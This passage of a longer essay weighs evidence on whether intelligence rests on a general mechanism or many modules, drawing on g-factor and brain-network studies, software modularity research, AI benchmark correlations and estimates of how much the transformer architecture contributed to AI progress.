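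In Thomson's model, a person's score is the total of many elements, so strong elements can make up for weak ones. In process overlap theory, however, a weak executive process limits performance no matter how good the specialised processes are. Suppose solving a problem requires one process of each kind to succeed, and the specialised process succeeds 90 per cent of the time. A person whose executive process succeeds 50 per cent of the time will solve 45 per cent of the problems. Perfecting the specialised process would raise this only to 50 per cent, while improving the executive process to 90 per cent would raise it to 81 per cent.

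Hanson could describe executive processes as unusually useful modules. His critics could answer that a few processes that limit performance on nearly every test are most of what they mean by a general mechanism. The multiple-demand network, which becomes active during many kinds of difficult task, is an obvious place to look for such processes.

### What could separate these accounts from a common cause

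More correlations between test scores will not settle the question. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary fitted Thomson's model and Spearman's to test scores in *Measuring mental capacity* and called them "statistically indistinguishable", although the two models describe the brain very differently. In his notes on *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), Shalizi suggests examining the pattern of individual scores instead. If a single ability determined people's true scores on three tests, plotting those scores in three dimensions would give points along a line. With thousands of abilities, the points could lie anywhere. Real scores contain random errors that blur the line, and Shalizi is not sure that this method would work.

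Changing one ability and measuring the others would be more informative. If training improved a common mechanism, scores should rise on every test that depends on *g*. On Thomson's model, the benefit should spread only to tests that share the improved elements. In the example with 1,000 elements, a 10 per cent improvement in every element one test uses would raise scores on another by only about 3.3 per cent. Under mutualism, the benefit should spread gradually as the improved ability helps the others to develop.

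Education is the largest such intervention. According to *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span*, current evidence suggests that schooling improves particular skills directly rather than acting through *g*. This could be because *g* is a real common cause that schools apparently fail to change, or because *g* emerges from narrower skills that influence each other, so that those skills are all schools can change.

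Process overlap theory predicts that tests will correlate more strongly among people with low scores than among people with high ones, because executive limits should matter most to people whose executive processes are weak. A common cause that only added the same amount to every test score would not produce this difference.

Even proof of a common cause would not establish a general mechanism. Good health could improve every module in the brain without being a mechanism for thinking. Hanson mentions brain chemistry as a possible cause of this type. He also suggests that people good at one kind of task may tend to have children with people good at another, which would make the abilities correlate in the next generation.

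A general mechanism also need not produce a general factor, because *g* describes only differences between people. If everyone had an equally good general learning mechanism, it would be essential to every test but contribute nothing to *g*. Cannell's theory that the brain is a universal learning machine therefore does not depend on how researchers explain *g*.

### Small links across the whole brain

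Buchanan and colleagues found weak links between *g* and connections almost everywhere in the brain. If *g* came from one mechanism in one place, the links might be expected to be concentrated there. The researchers analysed scans of 38,824 people aged 26 to 84 from three British studies, mostly from UK Biobank, whose participants were at least 45 when scanned. The scans track how water moves along white matter, the fibres that connect distant brain regions, and the researchers used them to map 818 connections among 85 regions.

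They measured each connection by the number of fibre paths that a computer traced between two regions, and by two indicators of the fibres' condition. They looked for links with *g* in about half of the people and kept 18,642 for a later check. Depending on the measure, 73 to 85 per cent of the regions had a statistically significant link with *g*, as did 40 to 53 per cent of the individual connections.

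In a sample this large, even a very small association can be statistically significant. The average association was between 0.03 and 0.05 for a single connection, up to 0.10 for a region, and about 0.2 for the number of paths across the whole brain. On an IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points, a person one standard deviation above average on this whole-brain measure would typically score about 3 points above average. For a typical single connection, the difference would be less than 1 point.

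When the researchers used all the connections together to predict *g* in the people they had kept back, predicted and actual scores correlated at between 0.13 and 0.26. The highest correlation accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in scores. Some of UK Biobank's tests were brief and not very reliable, so the true links may be stronger.

Brain size accounted for much of the strongest result. Larger brains have more traceable paths, and their number correlated with total brain volume at 0.80. Correcting for the size of each region reduced the average regional link from 0.10 to 0.03. Brain volume also correlates with *g* at about 0.3. Buchanan and colleagues argue that extra wiring may be one reason larger brains do better, so the correction may remove part of a real effect.

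The condition of the fibres was only weakly related to brain size, but it also had widespread links with *g*. Some of these links were stronger in older people, which suggests that they partly reflect how well a brain has aged.

Thomson's model predicts many small contributions from all over the brain, but general health or ageing could also have small effects throughout the brain. Buchanan and colleagues conclude that *g* reflects a capacity for coordinated processing rather than specific modules. Their results are compatible with this, but they measured the brain's wiring, not how well its modules worked.

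### Network neuroscience theory

*Network Neuroscience Theory of Human Intelligence* (2017) proposed a more ambitious theory, in which *g* arises from two properties of the whole brain's organisation. The first is a "small-world" layout, in which neighbouring regions form tight clusters but a signal can cross the whole network in a few steps. The second is the brain's ability to regroup its regions quickly for new problems.

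An early test compared five theories of intelligence by using brain connections to predict the scores of 297 students. Network neuroscience theory did best, according to the University of Illinois' *Study* (2022). In *The network architecture of general intelligence in the human connectome* (2026), Wilcox, Hemmatian and colleagues tested that theory on 831 healthy young adults from the Human Connectome Project, a large American collection of brain scans and test scores. They combined maps of physical wiring with recordings of resting brain activity to estimate how well each connection could carry information.

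Their results matched four of the theory's predictions. Connections that predicted *g* came from many networks, and weak, long-distance connections were important. The brains of people with higher scores had a more small-world layout and more regions with high "modal control", an estimate of how well a region can push the brain into states that are difficult to reach. Petrova (2026) reports in *Scientists just mapped the brain architecture that underlies human intelligence* that models of the whole brain made better predictions than models of single networks, and that the researchers checked their findings in another 145 people.

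*Regional, But Not Brain-Wide, Graph Theoretic Metrics* (Molloy, Taxali and colleagues, 2025), published in *Cerebral Cortex*, also found no meaningful relationship between *g* and measures that describe the whole brain with a single number, including small-world layout and efficiency. The study used brain scans of 5,937 children at rest and repeated the analysis with 847 adults.

Measures of individual regions predicted *g* much better than whole-brain measures did. According to *Global brain efficiency fails to predict general intelligence in large study* (Petrova, 2026), even all the whole-brain measures combined predicted almost nothing, while 15 of the 16 regional measures had a significant link with *g*. The best of these was how strongly a region connects to others in its own cluster. A model with all of the more than 87,000 connections made the best predictions, and the regional measures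 kept 36 to 39 per cent of its predictive power.

### How the studies can disagree

Differences between participants probably do not fully explain the disagreement, because the adults in both studies came from the Human Connectome Project. The disagreement is also narrower than it looks, because both teams found that information from the entire brain predicts *g* best. They differ on whether one number can summarise the relevant brain organisation.

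Averaging across brain regions can hide a strong pattern. In the children's scans, stronger connections within a region's own cluster were associated with higher scores in some regions, such as the tips of the temporal lobes, and lower scores in others, such as the striatum, deep in the brain. Suppose strengthening connections by a fixed amount adds 2 points in each of two regions and subtracts 2 points in each of two others. Strengthening the connections in all four by that amount would leave the score unchanged, so average strength would not predict scores even though each region affects them.

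Popp, Thiele and colleagues (2025), in *Structural-functional brain network coupling during cognitive demand reveals intelligence-relevant communication strategies*, found a similar contrast. They measured how closely activity in each region followed the brain's physical wiring, both at rest and during seven tasks. The whole-brain average was related to *g* in only one of these eight conditions, while the pattern across regions predicted *g* in seven. Predictions that combined all the tasks correlated with actual scores at 0.27.

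| Study | People | One number for the whole brain | Detailed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan and colleagues | 38,824 adults | Modest links, strongest for a measure tied to brain size | Correlation with *g* of up to 0.26 in new people |
| Wilcox and colleagues | 831 adults, then 145 more | Small-world layout linked to *g* | Whole brain predicted better than single networks |
| Molloy and colleagues | 5,937 children and 847 adults | No meaningful link | Regional measures predicted *g*, and all connections together did best |
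| Popp and colleagues | 764 adults, then 306 more | Link in one condition out of eight | Correlation with *g* of up to 0.27 |

The type of connection also matters. Buchanan and colleagues measured physical fibres, while Molloy and colleagues measured how far the activity of different regions rose and fell together at rest. Two regions can be active together without a direct fibre between them. Wilcox and colleagues combined both kinds of information, so their small-world measure differs from Molloy's despite having the same name. Activity at rest may also reveal little about how the brain regroups its regions for a hard problem.

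Still, the evidence for small-world layout is weak. *Investigating robust associations between functional connectivity based on graph theory and general intelligence* used four datasets covering more than 2,000 people and found no link between *g* and either efficiency or a measure of small-world layout. Its regional results did not replicate across the datasets, so claims about particular regions also warrant caution.

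A link between *g* and modal control is not good evidence that some regions direct the others. A region's modal control depends mathematically on the strength of its connections and tends to be high where they are weak. In *Structural and dynamic functional controllability*, Ng, Feusner and Hawco (2026) studied 945 people from the Human Connectome Project and found that modal control predicted test scores about as well as simple connection strength did. The theory had also led them to expect modal control to matter most for solving unfamiliar problems and a related measure to matter most for using acquired knowledge, but both measures predicted the two abilities about equally well.

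The success of whole-brain models does not prove that intelligence requires the whole brain. *Choosing explanation over performance* (Thiele, Faskowitz and colleagues, 2024) predicted *g* from the connections between 100 brain regions, and its predictions correlated with actual scores at 0.31. Leaving out any one network made no significant difference. In most conditions, the connections of a single network involved in thinking, including its links to other networks, predicted *g* about as well. Much the same information about *g* is therefore available in many places, as it would be if networks overlapped or if a common cause affected them all.

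A fair test of the organisation view would have to compare people with equally good individual skills, and none of these studies did. They also cannot show whether a certain kind of wiring makes people more intelligent or whether years of demanding mental work change the wiring.

### A general factor in AI benchmark scores

AI models have something like *g*, since models that do well on one benchmark, or standard test, usually do well on others. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto reported in 2024 that a single component accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in language models' scores on a set of common benchmarks, twice the usual figure for people. In 2025 Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave each model one number for its capability and predicted its score on a benchmark from the gap between that number and the benchmark's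 difficulty.

This does not mean that AI models have a stronger general mechanism than people. Developers train some models with thousands of times as much computation as others, while healthy adults' brains differ far less in size. Ruan and colleagues found that, within a family of similar models, the main component rose steadily with the logarithm of the computation used in training.

Differences in computation could produce a large general factor even if each skill depended on a separate part of the model. Suppose many models are spread evenly over five levels of computation, each ten times the one below, and each step up adds 10 points on all ten benchmarks. Differences in training data also move each score up or down by about 5 points, independently of the other scores. Computation then contributes a variance of 200 and training data a variance of 25, so any two benchmarks correlate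 at 200/225, or 0.89, and the first component accounts for 90 per cent of the variation. Among models at the same level of computation, the correlation is zero and no component accounts for more than a tenth of the variation.

The same thing would happen if psychologists gave one set of tests to children aged 5 to 15. Older children would do better on nearly everything, so even shoe size would correlate with vocabulary. Psychologists therefore compare people of the same age or adjust the scores for age. A comparable study of AI would use models trained with equal computation and similar data. It would also have to account for shared data and methods, which are common among models from one company, because 20 related models provide less evidence than 20 unrelated people.

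Some differences between AI models do not fit on a single scale. In a 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, Greg Burnham found that the largest pattern after general capability distinguished Anthropic's Claude models, which were relatively good at multi-step tasks and relatively weak at vision and mathematics. This pattern probably reflects what their developers chose to work on, which has no close parallel in human test scores.

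Applying more computation to a general learning method improves many of an AI model's skills at once, so these skills have a known common cause. This is better evidence for Sutton's view than *g* in people is for any general mechanism, but it concerns how models acquire their skills rather than the parts that carry them out. Han and colleagues found that a language model can use largely different specialised neurons for grammar and arithmetic. More training could still improve both sets together.

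## What large software systems show about modules and architecture

Much of Hanson's confidence that detail matters more than architecture comes from experience with software. Programs are easier to study than brains because researchers can read every part of them and companies keep records of each change. Ordinary software does not learn, so this evidence is about how parts are organised, not about designs for learning systems such as the transformer.

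### Two ways to divide one program

*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) uses a small indexing program to explain Parnas's rule about hiding design decisions. The program takes a list of lines, such as book titles, and lists each one under every word it contains. It repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end, so "Pride and Prejudice" also produces "and Prejudice Pride" and "Prejudice Pride and". It then sorts all the versions alphabetically, so a reader who remembers only the word "prejudice" can still find the book.

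Parnas divided this program in two ways. The first has five modules, which follow the order of the work. One reads the lines, one makes the shifted versions, one sorts them, one prints the result, and one controls the other four. He thought most programmers would choose something like this. The second has six modules, including one that only stores the lines, and each hides a design decision from the others. For example, the sorting module can get the third letter of the second word of a line without depending on how the computer stores the line.

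He then listed five changes that programmers might well want to make later.

| Change | Modules affected if each is a step in the work | Modules affected if each hides a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read input in a new format | 1 | 1 |
| Stop keeping all the lines in memory at once | All 5 | 1 |
| Store the characters in a different layout | All 5 | 1 |
| Store the shifted lines in full instead of an index to them | 3 | 1 |
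| Sort entries as the program needs them instead of all at once | At least 2 | 1 |

The five changes together require at least 16 alterations to modules under the first division and 5 under the second, although the two divisions have almost the same number of modules. Parnas chose the changes himself and estimated that a good programmer could write the whole program in a week or two, so the example illustrates his rule but does not test it.

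He also pointed out that the two versions could be identical once a computer had assembled them into the form it runs, so they would produce the same index at the same speed. Without a special tool to merge the modules' code, the second version might be slower, because its modules call each other so often. As with Simon's watches, good organisation makes the product easier to build and change but not necessarily better at its job.

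This limits what software can reveal about intelligence, but software still matters for Hanson's view because he expects minds to improve through a great many separate improvements to modules. The ease of improving modules separately depends on where the boundaries between them lie, and good boundaries are hard to find. Parnas admitted a mistake in his second division. He had specified that the shifting module would supply the shifted lines in a certain order, which needlessly ruled out a version that produced them in alphabetical order from the start.

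### How far a change can spread

A program with thousands of files has too many possible changes to list, so researchers use a measure called propagation cost. This is the average share of a program's files that a change to one file could affect, directly or indirectly.

Suppose six files form a chain in which each file after the first depends on the one before it. A change to the first file could affect all six, including itself. A change to the second could affect five, and a change to the last could affect only that file. The total is 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21 out of a possible 36, so the propagation cost is 58 per cent. If the same files form two separate chains of three, the total is 2 × (3 + 2 + 1) = 12, and the propagation cost is 33 per cent.

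A single extra dependency can greatly increase the propagation cost. If the first file in the chain of six also depends on the last, the chain becomes a loop. A change to any file could affect every other file, and the propagation cost rises from 58 to 100 per cent. The propagation cost is much lower when files only share a dependency. If five files all depend on a sixth but not on each other, the total is 6 + 5 = 11, or 31 per cent.

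Alan MacCormack, John Rusnak and Carliss Baldwin used this approach in *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (2006) to compare the Linux operating system with the web browser Mozilla. They chose versions with about 1,700 files each, because size affects the measure. Volunteers in many places had written Linux, while one company, Netscape, had written most of the early Mozilla code. The propagation cost was about 5 per cent for Linux and 17 per cent for Mozilla. On average, a change to one file could therefore affect nearly 90 files in Linux and nearly 300 in Mozilla.

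Mozilla's developers then reorganised their code, and within months its propagation cost fell below 3 per cent, lower than that of Linux.

An operating system and a browser do different jobs, which might explain some of the original difference, and the way people worked might explain more of it. MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin, in *Exploring the Duality between Product and Organizational Architectures*, discuss the hypothesis that products mirror the organisations that make them. For example, volunteers who rarely meet may have to write code in separate pieces. Comparing Mozilla before and after its reorganisation avoids both problems and shows that people can change a large program's organisation a great deal in a short time. But this compares only structure, so it does not establish that Mozilla became a better browser or that its developers worked faster.

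### What tangled code costs

Sturtevant (2013), in *System Design and the Cost of Architectural Complexity*, measured some of those practical effects at a successful software company, which he called Iron Bridge. He studied eight releases of its main product, each with 9,937 to 13,941 files. All the teams used the same tools and schedule, so he could compare parts of one program without differences between companies affecting the results.

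He classified each file by how many others it depended on and how many depended on it, counting indirect links. "Core" files scored high on both, and "peripheral" files scored low on both. Problems in much of the program can therefore affect a core file and spread through it to other files.

Core files needed 3.4 times as many bug fixes as peripheral files of the same size, age and internal complexity that had received the same number of other changes. A typical core file with simple contents needed a fix about once every five releases, while a similar peripheral file needed one about once every 17. Files that many others used but that depended on few themselves needed only 48 per cent more fixes than peripheral ones. Being used by many files is apparently much less of a problem than also depending on many.

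Sosa, Mihm and Browning (2013) also studied the connection between dependency loops and defects, using open-source projects, so the research extends beyond one company. However, neither study could randomly assign work to tangled files. Programmers may put the hardest tasks in the core, and users may notice more faults there because that code runs more often.

To measure productivity, Sturtevant compared the output of each of 178 developers in different releases. This was a good precaution, because the most productive quarter wrote about ten times as much code as the least productive quarter. He estimated that a typical developer would write 5,359 lines per release when working only outside the core and 3,594 when working only in it, a fall of 33 per cent. The fall was about 43 per cent when he counted only new features and 44 per cent when he counted only bug fixes. Sturtevant summarises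 the effect as a drop of 50 per cent, which is higher than any of these estimates. He adds that the real loss may be even larger, because people in the core also have more bugs to fix, which is slower work. Lines of code are a crude measure of output, since a short change to the core could be worth more than a long one elsewhere.

The results on staff turnover are the least reliable. Of 108 developers, 17 left during the study or the four years after it. Those who left had written an average of 87 per cent of their code in core files, compared with 71 per cent for those who stayed. In a model that allowed for output, seniority and several other factors, the chance of leaving rose from 5 per cent for the developer with the smallest share of work in the core to 44 per cent for the one with the largest. But 17 departures are very few for a model with seven explanatory factors. Sturtevant also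 suggests that the best developers may both work in the core and receive the best offers from other companies.

These effects lie in the middle of Hanson's range for how much architecture might matter, from 1 per cent to a factor of 100. Sturtevant speculated that if Iron Bridge reorganised its code so that developers did 50 per cent of their work in the core instead of 70 per cent, their output would rise by about 10 per cent. That would be worth a lot to the company but would not put it far ahead of all its rivals.

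The study probably understates how much architecture can matter, because it covers only one successful company. Sturtevant points out that uncontrolled complexity has ruined other firms, whose code was not in his sample. His results therefore fit the claim that architecture hardly matters less well than Hanson's more careful claim that it makes no huge difference among *reasonable* designs.

### The case for detail and reuse

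Iron Bridge's records also contain evidence for Hanson's view. Over the eight releases, the code grew from about 5.6 million lines to 7.2 million, but Sturtevant describes its overall structure as "remarkably stable". About a third of the lines developers changed were bug fixes. So most of the work went into details within an existing structure, as Hanson would expect in a mature system.

However, the core grew from 35 to 49 per cent of the files, and its growth accounts for about 85 per cent of the increase in total files. The program's general layout hardly changed, but much more of it became tangled. People can gradually change a system's architecture by adding one detail at a time, without deciding to change it.

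The growth of shared libraries, which are collections of ready-made modules, is better evidence for Hanson's view. In 2025 a programmer who had reread Parnas's paper wrote the indexing program in about two dozen lines within minutes. Parnas had estimated that it would take a week or two, more than a hundred times as long. Modern programming languages come with routines for splitting text and sorting lists, so the programmer only had to combine them. No difference in architecture that Sturtevant measured had nearly as large an effect.

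Reuse of shared modules is also very common in commercial software. In 2024 the software company Synopsys reported that 96 per cent of the 1,067 commercial codebases it had examined contained open-source code, and that 77 per cent of all the code in them was open source.

But modules only partly explain the faster indexing program. A modern programming language is a general design that makes almost every program easier to write. Memory is also now so cheap that programmers no longer have to worry about how to pack characters into it, which was one of the difficult decisions in 1972.

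Reuse also depends on good boundaries. A sorting routine can serve both payroll software and search engines because it doesn't depend on the details of either. Parnas saw the same benefit when his team built a program to translate a simple programming language. The team had divided the program so that each module hid a design decision from the others. The same division worked for several different kinds of translator, and many of the routines needed only slight changes. The usual division into processing steps would not have carried over to the other translators.

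Hanson acknowledged in 2014 that modules are often hard to reuse. Software tends to be fragile and to depend on its surroundings, he wrote, so a lot of innovation consists of writing new modules that resemble old ones but work in slightly different situations. This explains why mature systems contain so much special-case detail. It also means that some of the detail exists only because programmers could not find a more general module that worked.

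The value of modules may also be very uneven. At Iron Bridge, the number of files that directly depended on a given file followed a power law, so a few files were useful to very many others. Hanson expects a pattern like this, but his argument also depends on the many less popular modules supplying most of the total value, and dependency counts cannot show whether they do.

### Why good division makes many modules more valuable

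Baldwin and her colleague Kim Clark, who studied the economics of design at Harvard Business School, offer a way to combine these two kinds of evidence. *Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems* (2006) gives three reasons for dividing a system: to make its complexity manageable, to let people work in parallel and to allow for an uncertain future.

Clark and Baldwin's (2002) main argument in *The Option Value of Modularity in Design* concerns the third reason. They borrow the idea of an option from finance, where it means the right to do something without the obligation to do it. A designer who tries a new version of a module has an option to use it, and can go back to the old version if the new one is worse.

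A simple example shows how valuable this can be. Suppose a system has ten parts, and each attempt to redesign a part is equally likely to make the system one point better or one point worse.

1. If the parts are so entangled that designers must accept or reject all ten changes together, they keep the new system only when the successes outnumber the failures. The average gain is about 1.2 points.
2. If the parts are separate modules, designers keep each success and discard each failure. They can expect five successes, so the average gain is 5 points.
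3. With 100 parts instead of ten, the average gains are about 4 points and 50 points.

Dividing a system well makes the attempts about four times as valuable with ten modules and more than 12 times as valuable with 100. In this example, architecture matters more as the number of modules increases.

Separate modules also make it easier to try several ideas at once. *The Fundamental Theorem of Design Economics* analyses the value of making parallel attempts and keeping the best. If two teams independently redesign each of the ten modules above, the chance that at least one team succeeds is 75 per cent per module, and the average total gain rises from 5 points to 7.5. Baldwin and Clark (2006) apply similar reasoning to open-source software in *The Architecture of Participation*. In their model, developers have stronger reasons to join and contribute to a project when the program is more modular,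 because they can exchange useful pieces of work.

Clark and Baldwin subtract the cost of dividing a system from the value of its modules. If setting up the boundaries in the ten-part system takes away 4 points, the modular version gains only 1 point in the first round of redesign, slightly less than the entangled one. Dividing the system becomes worthwhile if designers can use the same boundaries for many rounds.

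The example also assumes that each change is good or bad regardless of the others, and that designers can tell which changes are good. Some improvements work only if several modules change together, and fixed boundaries make these harder to find. Baldwin and Clark's argument is therefore strongest for a system whose designers already know roughly how to divide it into modules.

Hanson could accept all this and reply that companies soon come to share good module boundaries. If they all use the same standard interfaces, they will differ mainly in the quality of their modules. That is a reasonable defence of his claim that no single project will get far ahead of the others, but architecture would still be important even if every company shared it.

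### How far a mind resembles a large program

In 1988 the philosopher Cherniak, in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, compared the mind with large software by estimating how big a program would be if it could represent everything in a human mind. He estimated about 100,000 words and concepts, 100,000 general facts, 100,000 items for goals, 600,000 patterns for perception and movement, and 2 million personal memories. The total is about 3 million, though he also used a figure of 10 million to allow for error.

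Cherniak compared the mind's program with the software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned American shield against nuclear missiles. That software was estimated at up to 10 million lines, and Parnas had resigned from an official advisory panel in 1985 because he thought nobody could make it trustworthy. If a mind has 10 million elements of about 100 statements each, its program would have about a billion statements, 100 times as many. Studies that Cherniak cited found about one bug per 100 statements even in properly tested software, so a program for the mind might contain 10 million bugs.

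He concluded that people could never fully understand or check such a program, partly because of its size and partly because he expected it to be a "kludge", a patchwork of inelegant procedures that each work only in some situations. This is very close to Hanson's picture of a mind full of irreducible detail.

But more than two thirds of the 3 million elements are personal memories, such as what someone had for lunch on a particular day. Most of these aren't modules in Hanson's sense, because they don't help with many tasks. At 100 statements each, the 3 million elements would make a program about 30 times as long as the missile software, or only about nine times as long without the memories. Cherniak admitted that these numbers are very rough, and they depend on his assumptions about what counts as one element.

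Cherniak also disagreed with Hanson's picture. He thought a mind's beliefs are so interconnected that no one could fully divide its program into clean modules, and an error in one place could spread almost anywhere. He suggested that people's failure to connect all their beliefs may protect them by keeping some errors from spreading. A mind that brought every belief to bear on every other would have a propagation cost close to 100 per cent.

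Cherniak's comparison, like Cannell's argument about the size of the genome, supports the idea of a general learner. Cherniak estimated that the genetic instructions for the brain would fill between 10,000 and 30,000 typed pages, far less than the missile software and less still than the mind's program. He also left open the possibility that a simpler program with a different structure could be as intelligent as a person.

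The biggest difference between software and minds is who improves them. Parnas wanted programmers to be able to understand one module at a time, and Sturtevant's developers probably struggled in the core because nobody could keep track of so many dependencies. A training program adjusts all of a neural network's parameters together, so it can improve a network that no person understands.

Software is therefore good evidence about systems that people improve by hand, which is how Hanson long expected AI to progress, but weaker evidence about systems that learn. It falls somewhere in between for evolved systems, because evolution works without understanding but benefits when one part can change without harming the rest. Clune and colleagues saw this benefit in their evolved networks when the task changed.

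### Code written by AI

AI now writes a large amount of ordinary software, so it matters whether it preserves or weakens good boundaries between modules. In a 2025 report, GitClear, a company that sells tools for analysing code, examined 211 million changed lines from 2020 to 2024. Copied lines rose from 8.3 per cent of changes in 2021 to 12.3 per cent in 2024, while moved lines fell from about 25 per cent to less than 10 per cent. Programmers often move code when they turn it into a module that several parts of a program can share, so these figures suggest that they were copying more and reorganising less.

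The change coincided with the spread of AI coding tools, but GitClear did not compare programmers who used the tools with similar programmers who did not. In 2025, Hao He and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared about 800 open-source projects that had adopted the AI coding tool Cursor with similar projects that had not. Adopting Cursor led to a large increase in output that soon faded, and a lasting increase of about 40 per cent in the complexity of the code.

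That measure covers how complicated the code is inside each function, not how the parts of a program depend on each other. In Sturtevant's study, internal complexity was associated with more bugs but had no significant link to productivity or staff turnover, while tangled dependencies were linked to all three. The Cursor results are therefore a reason to expect more bugs, but they provide little evidence about architecture. Both studies also cover tools from 2025 or earlier, and AI models have become much better at programming since.

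Propagation cost alone would not be a reliable test, because copying code can make a program look more modular. Five files that share a sixth have a propagation cost of 31 per cent. If an AI gives each of the five its own copy and deletes the shared file, none depends on any other, and the figure falls to 5/25, or 20 per cent. But a programmer who finds a bug in the copied code now has to fix it in five places. A better test would repeat Parnas's comparison by asking AI agents to make the same changes to a well-divided program and a tangled one that do the same job. If the agents did almost equally well on both, much of the extra work caused by tangled code would come from the limits of human programmers.

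## How much of the progress in AI came from architecture

Language models are a better test of Hanson's view than hand-written software, because engineers can change a model's architecture and keep nearly everything else the same. In 2014, Hanson wrote on Overcoming Bias that reasonable architectures had never differed hugely in his experience, and that good ideas usually have to wait for cheaper hardware. Experiments on language models connect these claims, because one architecture did make a huge difference, but probably only on computers far more powerful than any he had used.

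### An old design against a new one

Researchers compare training methods by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the computation needed to reach the same performance. If an old design needs 800 units of computation to reach a certain score and a new one needs 100, the gain is 8. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues compared hundreds of published language models and estimated a total gain of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They credited part of this to the transformer, but there was still no precise breakdown of the total.

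In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models to look for the source of the gain. They compared transformers with an older design, the LSTM (long short-term memory network). An LSTM processes a text one fragment at a time and keeps a running summary of fixed size, so a detail from the first page must remain in that summary through thousands of updates to influence how the model processes the last page. A transformer can access the first page directly.

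The researchers trained the LSTM and the transformer on the same collection of web pages and tuned the training of each separately. They measured each model's error in predicting the next fragment of text, then subtracted the error that no model could avoid because text is partly unpredictable. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target for the remaining error, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

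The gap widened because transformers make better use of extra computation. In both designs, the avoidable error follows a power law:

avoidable error = *A* × *C*^−α

*C* is the amount of computation, *A* is a constant, and α is 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times as much computation therefore cuts the transformer's avoidable error by about 19 per cent and the LSTM's by about 14 per cent. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's computation multiplies its compute-equivalent gain by 10^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about 2.4.

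Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the scale of leading 2023 models and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold. Successive gains multiply, so the fair way to divide the total among them is to compare their logarithms, which add.

| Change | Gain | Logarithm (base 10) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Better balance of data and model size | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
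| All other changes in the estimate | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The change of design accounts for 2.55/3.53, or 72 per cent, of the gain. The next largest gain came from a better training recipe rather than a better architecture. Advice published in 2020 implied that a developer with 100 times as much computation should make the model about 29 times as large but train it on only 3.5 times as much text. Research in 2022 found that both should grow about equally, by roughly ten times each. The estimate of 3.7 assumes that developers followed the old advice and then the new, but outsiders cannot confirm this for many models.

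Most of the other changes gave less than a twofold gain each. They included new ways to represent each fragment's position in the text and to keep the numbers inside the model within a sensible range. The changes also partly duplicated each other. If the separately measured gains had multiplied, the modern transformer would have been 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM at small scale, instead of 7.9 times. This weakens the case for expecting a long series of small improvements to add up to a large one.

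### Why Hanson could have missed it

A 352-fold gain is well above 100, the top of Hanson's range for how much architecture might matter. The LSTM was a strong design before 2017 and researchers chose it for serious work, which weakens the possible objection that it was not a reasonable alternative.

His observations from the 1980s and early 1990s may still have been accurate. The 7.9-fold gain appeared in transformers trained with about 10^15 arithmetic operations. A computer doing 10 million operations a second, which was respectable at the time, would have needed about three years to do that many. If the trend also holds at smaller scales, a 12-day training run on the same computer would have shown a less than 1.5-fold gain, which a researcher could easily have attributed to careful tuning.

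Hanson is also right about the designs that came after the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer without four of the main improvements made since 2017, and extra computation helped it almost as much as the modern version (α was 0.089, compared with 0.093). So there has been one very large difference between architectures and many small ones, which looks more like his steep power law than the flat one his argument needs.

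### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest model in these experiments had about 29 million parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion, around 6,000 times as many. The 2023 figures therefore come from extending two curves across about five powers of ten. An earlier version of the study extrapolated about as far, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes that extrapolation as heroic.

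Small errors in the slopes change the estimate greatly when the curves are extrapolated this far. Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two values of α by 25 per cent in each direction. When they kept the curves fixed at a point within the experiments, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they let the whole curve move, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The change of design and the rebalancing of data still accounted for most of the gain in every case, so this conclusion is more robust than the estimate of 3,360.

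A bigger worry is that researchers have spent years learning how to scale up transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. But independent estimates at intermediate scales are also large. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that switching from LSTMs to transformers gave a 77-fold gain at the scale of 2017. Ho and colleagues had earlier attributed a 60-fold gain to the switch, and another team estimated a gain of between 20-fold and 50-fold.

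### Design and computation together

Over roughly the same period, the computation used to train leading models grew by a factor of about 10 million, or seven orders of magnitude. Better methods gave a total gain of about three and a half orders of magnitude. On a logarithmic scale, computation therefore accounted for about two thirds of the combined growth, and the change to transformers accounted for about a quarter.

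These shares are useful for comparison, but they make the two causes look more independent than they are. At 10^16 operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the progress in methods might amount to only a 20-fold gain. Most of the transformer's advantage would never have appeared without the growth in computation, and the extra computation would have produced much less progress without the transformer. Sutton's bitter lesson fits this history well if "methods that can use more computation" are understood to be rare and valuable designs.

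The connection can also make progress in methods look smoother than it was, because a single old invention becomes more valuable every time someone builds a larger computer. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, published estimates suggest that the computation needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months. Gundlach and colleagues show that the apparent rate of progress depends on the baseline. The same series of modern transformers appears to improve by 63 per cent a year when compared with an LSTM and not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer. The steady halving therefore need not reflect the steady supply of small inventions that Hanson would expect.

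### What better data contributed

Gundlach and colleagues did not test improvements in training data, which may have mattered more than any change in architecture after 2017. An Epoch AI essay compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, which is the essay's best guess, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2. The two designs are not very different, so better data could explain part of the gain in efficiency.

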